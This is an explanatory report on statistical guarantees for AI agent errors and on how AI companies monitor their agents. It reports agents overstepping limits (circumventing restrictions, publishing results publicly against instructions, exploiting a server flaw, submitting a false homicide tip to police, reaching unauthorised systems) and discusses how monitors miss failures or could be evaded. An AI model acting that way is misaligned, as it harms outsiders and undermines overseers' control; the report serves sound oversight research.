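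In the simple version, a threshold keeps its permission for good, so the proof assumes that a safe threshold stays safe. An update could break this assumption by making the model wrong more often but no less confident. Khosravi and Huo describe another version that cancels all permissions at scheduled times and divides its error budget by the same 6/(π²r²) rule. Regaining permission takes about 100 to 400 questions, and the system withholds every answer until then. A company could schedule the cancellations for its own updates but not for changes it doesn't know about.

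### Tests on reordered medical and mathematics questions

Khosravi and Huo created shifts by changing the order of the questions, for example by putting easy ones first. Twelve conditions used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with limits of 5%, 10% and 20% wrong answers. Four used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a limit of 5%. They ran each condition ten times. The table compares the method with conformal risk control and two other methods that fix their threshold in advance, Learn Then Test and conformal factuality.

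| Method | Conditions with a broken limit | Conditions with every answer withheld | Runs with a broken limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0 of 160 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 36 of 160 |
| Learn Then Test | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 40 of 160 |
| Conformal factuality | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 51 of 160 |
| Release everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 160 of 160 |

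On reordered MedQA questions with a 20% limit, Learn Then Test and conformal factuality broke the limit in all ten runs. Conformal risk control broke its limit in two of the GSM8K conditions. Conformal Selective Acting never broke a limit, but in 90 of its 160 runs it released nothing, so it could not have broken one. Better evidence for it comes from the comparison with conformal risk control, which withheld everything just as often and still broke its limit in four of the other seven conditions.

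How many answers the method withholds depends on how good the model is and how strict the limit is. On MedQA in random order, with a 20% limit, it released 39% of the answers, and 11% of those were wrong. With a 5% or 10% limit, it released none. On GSM8K, where the model was wrong only 5% of the time, it released 72% of the answers under a 5% limit.

Besides the tests that reordered questions, Khosravi and Huo ran tests that changed the model itself by fine-tuning it after every 100 questions. The method again had no violations in 100 runs and released at least 52% of the answers. But the count of violations was lenient, because it left out the first 500 released answers and because the guarantee allows some excess over the limit, which shrinks as the system releases more answers. In the test on mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers so far reached 57.7% in at least one run, against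 a limit of 40%, and this did not count as a violation.

The method also needs a verdict on every answer, including the withheld ones, because the answers that the current threshold blocks are the only evidence for approving a more permissive one. In the experiments, a program compared each answer with the known correct answer almost instantly. An organisation with such a program wouldn't need the method, since it could block every answer that failed the check. The method is useful when a verdict costs too much to obtain every time or arrives after the organisation has to decide whether to release the answer.

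Khosravi and Huo tested the first of these cases by checking only some of the answers. When they checked one in ten, the first permission took 705 questions instead of 70, and the share of answers released fell from 93% to 47%. Six of 20 runs broke the limit, compared with one of 20 under full checking. In theory, sparse checking should only slow the method down. The difference between six runs and one could be due to chance, but it is a reason for caution.

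### Adjusting caution after each failure

Both of these guarantees assume something about how the system's behaviour can change. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, make no assumption about the distribution of the data, which an adversary could even choose. Their rule makes the system more cautious after a failure and less cautious after a success. If c_t is the level of caution at step t, ℓ_t is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and α is the target failure rate, then

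c_(t+1) = c_t + η(ℓ_t − α),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, each failure raises caution by 0.095 and each success lowers it by 0.005, so 19 successes cancel one failure.

Adding up the adjustments over T steps shows why the average stays under control:

average failure rate = α + (final caution − initial caution)/(ηT).

The one assumption is that failures stop when the system is cautious enough. Caution can then rise at most one step above that safe level, so the second term shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the safe level is 1 and the system starts at 0, the bound on the average is 5% + 11/T, which is 16% after 100 tasks, 6.1% after 1,000 and 5.1% after 10,000.

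In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied the rule to a language-model agent that played text adventure games with ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions for usefulness, and five copies of a weaker model scored them for qualities such as honesty and harm. The rule lowered an action's usefulness rating in proportion to both the level of caution and how far its scores differed from those of the least harmful action available. In one game of 100 steps, violation rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, compared with 21.5% without the rule. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without any restriction. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified violations for the controller, so these results also depend on that model's judgement.

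### A good average with a bad week

The guarantee limits only the average over the whole deployment. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks a week, succeeds at all of them for 19 weeks, then fails all of them in week 20. Its average failure rate is 5%, so it has met a 5% target.

The rule could even contribute to such a week. The 19,000 successes lower caution by 95 units, and the 1,000 failures then raise it by 95, back to its starting level, so the agent is less cautious during the bad week than on its first day. The team can prevent this by not letting caution fall below its starting level, and the bound on the average still holds. If the safe level is 1, caution would then reach it after 11 failures in a row, but only if the team learns of each failure before the agent's next task.

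Lekeufack and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale when they simulated a robot crossing a crowded area. They set the rule to keep the robot's average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. With one setting of η, the average was 3.3 metres, but the robot still collided with someone. With larger adjustments, it avoided collisions but still came within 1.3 metres of people.

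### Errors found late or impossible to undo

Conformal decision theory is the least suitable of the three when errors cannot be undone, because the agent becomes more cautious only after it has done harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the approach is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. They also prove that a delay of up to D steps in learning outcomes loosens the bound by D/T after T steps. If the agent does 1,000 tasks a week and the team learns the outcomes two weeks later, the bound in the earlier example is about 25% after ten weeks and 9% after a year.

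Certified Adaptive Refresh suits an agent whose errors come to light late but can be repaired, such as one that files documents in the wrong place. The method needs many failures before it can respond. If the allowance is 12.1% and the true rate rises to 16%, raising the alarm takes about 560 labelled outcomes, about 90 of them failures, even with a perfectly chosen bet. The delay before a label arrives may also depend on the outcome. A user might notice a missing file only months later but confirm a good result at once, so early labels would make the agent look better than it is. The theorem covers neither this case nor an update that arrives while the team is still waiting for labels. The team could postpone the update or wait a fixed time before counting any outcome.

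Conformal Selective Acting is the best of the three for actions that cannot be undone, because when verdicts are late, the agent waits for permission instead of acting. However, the team needs verdicts on actions the agent never took. A person can judge a drafted email or a proposed deletion without carrying it out, but some consequences appear only after an action is taken. Late verdicts become dangerous again once the agent has permission to act at a given threshold, since it could go on acting for weeks after an update had made that threshold unsafe. The team should therefore cancel permissions at every update it knows about.

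Permitting a threshold also takes a long time when the limit is strict. With a limit of one failure in 1,000, the method requires about 5,000 successes in a row before it permits a threshold, even if the gambler always makes the largest allowed bet. With the much smaller bets that Khosravi and Huo's formula would give here, it requires about 5 million. Even then, the method allows some failures. If a single failure would be unacceptable, such as deleting a company's only backup, the agent should not be able to take the action without a person's approval.

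## How AI companies monitor working agents and who checks the monitors

Requiring a person's approval works for a few dangerous actions, but people can't approve every step of thousands of coding sessions. AI companies instead have a language model read the sessions and pass the worst ones to people. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it does this for the coding agents its employees use.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

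The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It reads everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and private reasoning. Unlike the monitor in Anthropic's auto mode, it sees the agent's account of what it intended, which is useful evidence if that account is honest.

The more serious cases reach a human reviewer within 30 minutes. An agent can delete a folder in a second, so this review mostly limits how long a problem continues and supplies examples for later tests.

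OpenAI monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest comes mainly from custom or local setups, which may well lack other safeguards too, so the unmonitored sessions may have a higher failure rate than the monitored ones. If 0.1% of sessions are unmonitored, ten million sessions would include 10,000 unmonitored ones.

The monitor caught agents trying to get around restrictions, upload files to the public internet and give their users malicious instructions. OpenAI had found no sabotage, no scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) and no sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It attributed the misbehaviour mostly to agents being too eager to finish the user's task. Some cases were hard to classify. After an automated program asked one agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began replying with destructive commands addressed to whoever was asking.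 OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while one reader thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

The main evidence that the monitor works is that it flagged every case employees had reported independently, as well as others they had not. If there were 20 such reports, catching all of them would put the miss rate below 14% with 95% confidence, but only for failures that employees notice. The miss rate for failures they overlook, which are the main reason to have a monitor, is unknown. OpenAI used the same monitoring to measure the real failure rates it compared with those in its simulated coding sessions, so a failure the monitor can't detect could be missing from both sets of rates.

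Some readers objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself. The monitoring team agreed that this was a concern, but said that several monitors, including older models, read each session. Adding monitors helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 20% of failures would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they missed the same ones. The team also said that an agent planning to evade detection would currently reveal the plan in its reasoning, and that testing the monitor on models trained to hide their reasoning was a high priority.

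### A monitor that can pause the run

By July 2026, OpenAI had found that reviewing sessions afterwards was not enough for a model that works alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures by such a model during limited internal use. Pre-deployment tests had not covered these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it also published them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but others working on the same benchmark had already seen the method and later used it.

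In some failures, each step looked acceptable but the sequence as a whole was not. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether the agent may continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, but it gives no counts. The test also favoured the safeguards, because OpenAI had designed them after studying these failures. OpenAI points out that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so a replay without an alarm may mean only that the agent behaved well that time.

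OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks. This is encouraging, though a fully successful circumvention might have gone unnoticed. The first version of the safeguards interrupted users too often, and OpenAI has been trying to reduce these interruptions without weakening the protection. It can only tell whether it has succeeded by measuring missed detections as well as false alarms.

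### Failures that nobody had listed

A monitor that looks for known kinds of misbehaviour can overlook new ones. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI searches for new kinds using the reactions of ChatGPT's users. A judge reads past conversations, where users' settings permit it, and looks for those in which the user's mood worsens. It then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. Finally, a model groups the cases by theme.

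One user, for example, made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows without making a backup, and the user replied that all the data was gone. A judge given only the request and the code might have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI's models were about twice as likely to break the company's rules in conversations where the user's mood worsened as in other conversations, so mood is informative but a weak filter. If mood worsens in 5% of conversations, those conversations contain less than 10% of all violations. Tracking mood would seldom reveal a failure that pleases users, such as GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. The method is also harder to apply to an agent that works alone, because the user may not react until the job is finished, if at all.

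Sheahan tested the judges against labels from human experts. GPT-5 detected problems better than the older models o3 and o1, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'. The test set contained a larger share of problems than real traffic does, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in deployment. For example, if a judge catches 90% of problems and flags 5% of harmless conversations, about 95% of its alarms would be correct when half the conversations contain a problem, but only about 15% would be correct when 1% of them do.

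### A false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web tool. Most of these actions were what the company calls "persistence", working around an obstacle when Claude should stop.

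The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone nearby who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

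A monitor that checked the model's actions only against its written instructions might have allowed this action. When Yang and colleagues tested the monitors in coding products, missing rules also explained most of the misses.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Counting from 18 July, Anthropic took 81 days to find the tip and tell the police. Its monitoring did not stop the tip in July, but the spam label seems to have kept it from wasting detectives' time.

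Anthropic notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and began changing Claude's training. It described the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The cut-off protects outsiders from the company's evaluations but not from customers' agents, which still use the web.

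Anthropic had already added a monitor after earlier incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that runs during tests and looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a much stronger response than reviewing the action later, but the classifier probably would not have flagged the police tip, because that task was supposed to use live web pages.

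### Finding the records to monitor

The earlier incidents show that a company can also miss a failure because nobody searched the right records. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July.

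That search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed some. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

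The search found all the known cases, which is a good check, but there were only four. Even if they were independent, the 95% upper bound on the search's miss rate would be 53%. The cases were also similar, since all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they show little about whether the search would find other kinds of incidents.

Other companies have similar difficulties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) summarises what participants found hard. Logging was difficult across distributed infrastructure, where different machines hold different parts of the record. Communication delays can make it impossible to record what every agent is doing at the same moment.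 Some employees also use AI tools through personal accounts, which their employer's logs don't capture.

Complete logs don't help if no monitor reads them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

### Planted cases and human review

Once a company has the records, it still needs to know how many failures its monitor misses. NIST's participants complained of a lack of ground truth, or reliable labels showing which outputs were wrong. After deployment, such labels are often late, expensive or unavailable.

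Human reviewers usually see the sessions that the monitor flagged. Their verdicts show how many alarms were justified but not how many failures raised no alarm. To estimate the number of missed failures, reviewers must also read sessions that the monitor passed, but a random sample of these is almost useless when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions contain a serious failure and the monitor catches 80. A random sample of 3,000 passed sessions has a 94% chance of containing none of the other 20. If the monitor had missed all 100, the sample would still have a 74% chance of containing none. Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by reading sessions on which two monitors disagree, or sessions that scored just below the alarm threshold.

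Real failures are scarce, so a tester can plant sessions known to be unacceptable and count how many the monitor flags. Auto mode's results suggest that planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones, so a low miss rate on them can be misleading. OpenAI's replays are more realistic because they use real failures as test cases, but they cover only failures that somebody has already found.

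A third option is to have someone try to get past the monitor. This is a harder test because the tester can look for weak points and keep changing the approach. In October 2026, METR did this in a pilot exercise and found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Outside testers are useful because a team that tests its own monitor is likely to overlook the same attacks it overlooked when building it.

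### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

METR also examined how much monitoring contributes to Anthropic's case that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, partly because monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved. The previous report rated the risk one level lower, at "very low". An appendix describes the internal monitoring, including how Anthropic evaluated it and where it falls short.

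Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

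If the main reason for thinking the risk is low is that the models have limited abilities, that reason weakens with each more capable model, even one that behaves exactly as the last one did. The argument would then have to depend more on the safeguards, and METR had doubts about those too. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

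METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If that doubt is justified, the finding of low risk is weak evidence that the risk was low. For example, if the methods reported low risk 95% of the time when the risk was low and 80% of the time when it was high, a report of low risk would multiply the odds that the risk was low by only 1.19.

METR describes its own review as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's account of its monitoring but couldn't test the monitoring itself. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. Its comments before publication led to minor changes, mostly clearer wording, and METR kept all its conclusions.

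### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Both companies have since given outside evaluators more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. The six METR staff can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave them hardware and a place to work. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

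OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | What the company can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Redact or veto |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk team can use | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
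| Four organisations at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation a broad view, which should help it notice a gap that nobody thought to ask about, such as a forgotten set of transcripts. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations, which are less likely to share blind spots, but an agreed scope could leave none of them responsible for checking such a gap. In a separate agreement about the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic let METR read transcripts from outside the period in question and allowed employees to share confidential information. That investigation was to run for eight weeks initially, with an option to extend.

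Wider access also gives the company more to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

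Inspectors with this access can publicly disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Inspecting a system that keeps changing

Participants in NIST's workshops said that outside evaluations often happen only once, and asked how to make them continuous. They also had no settled way to choose a baseline, decide how large a deviation should trigger a review, or tell when a model had become stale. These are opinions from 2025, and Rao and colleagues did not measure how common each problem was.

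Drift is difficult to detect when a company acts quickly on what its monitor finds. OpenAI, for example, turns failures from real use into new tests and improves the model against them. If alarms then become rarer, the agent may be behaving better, or it may be misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. The monitor is also likely to change with new releases, because OpenAI uses its most powerful models as monitors. Stored sessions with known labels would help to distinguish these explanations, as they do for a judge.

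A request to delay publication therefore does more harm here than in most kinds of audit. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from agents working inside the companies. The assessment period for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* ended on 16 March, before OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model. METR's November review of the risk report covered models from 15 July, 113 days earlier, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published the same day as the review, covered the previous month.
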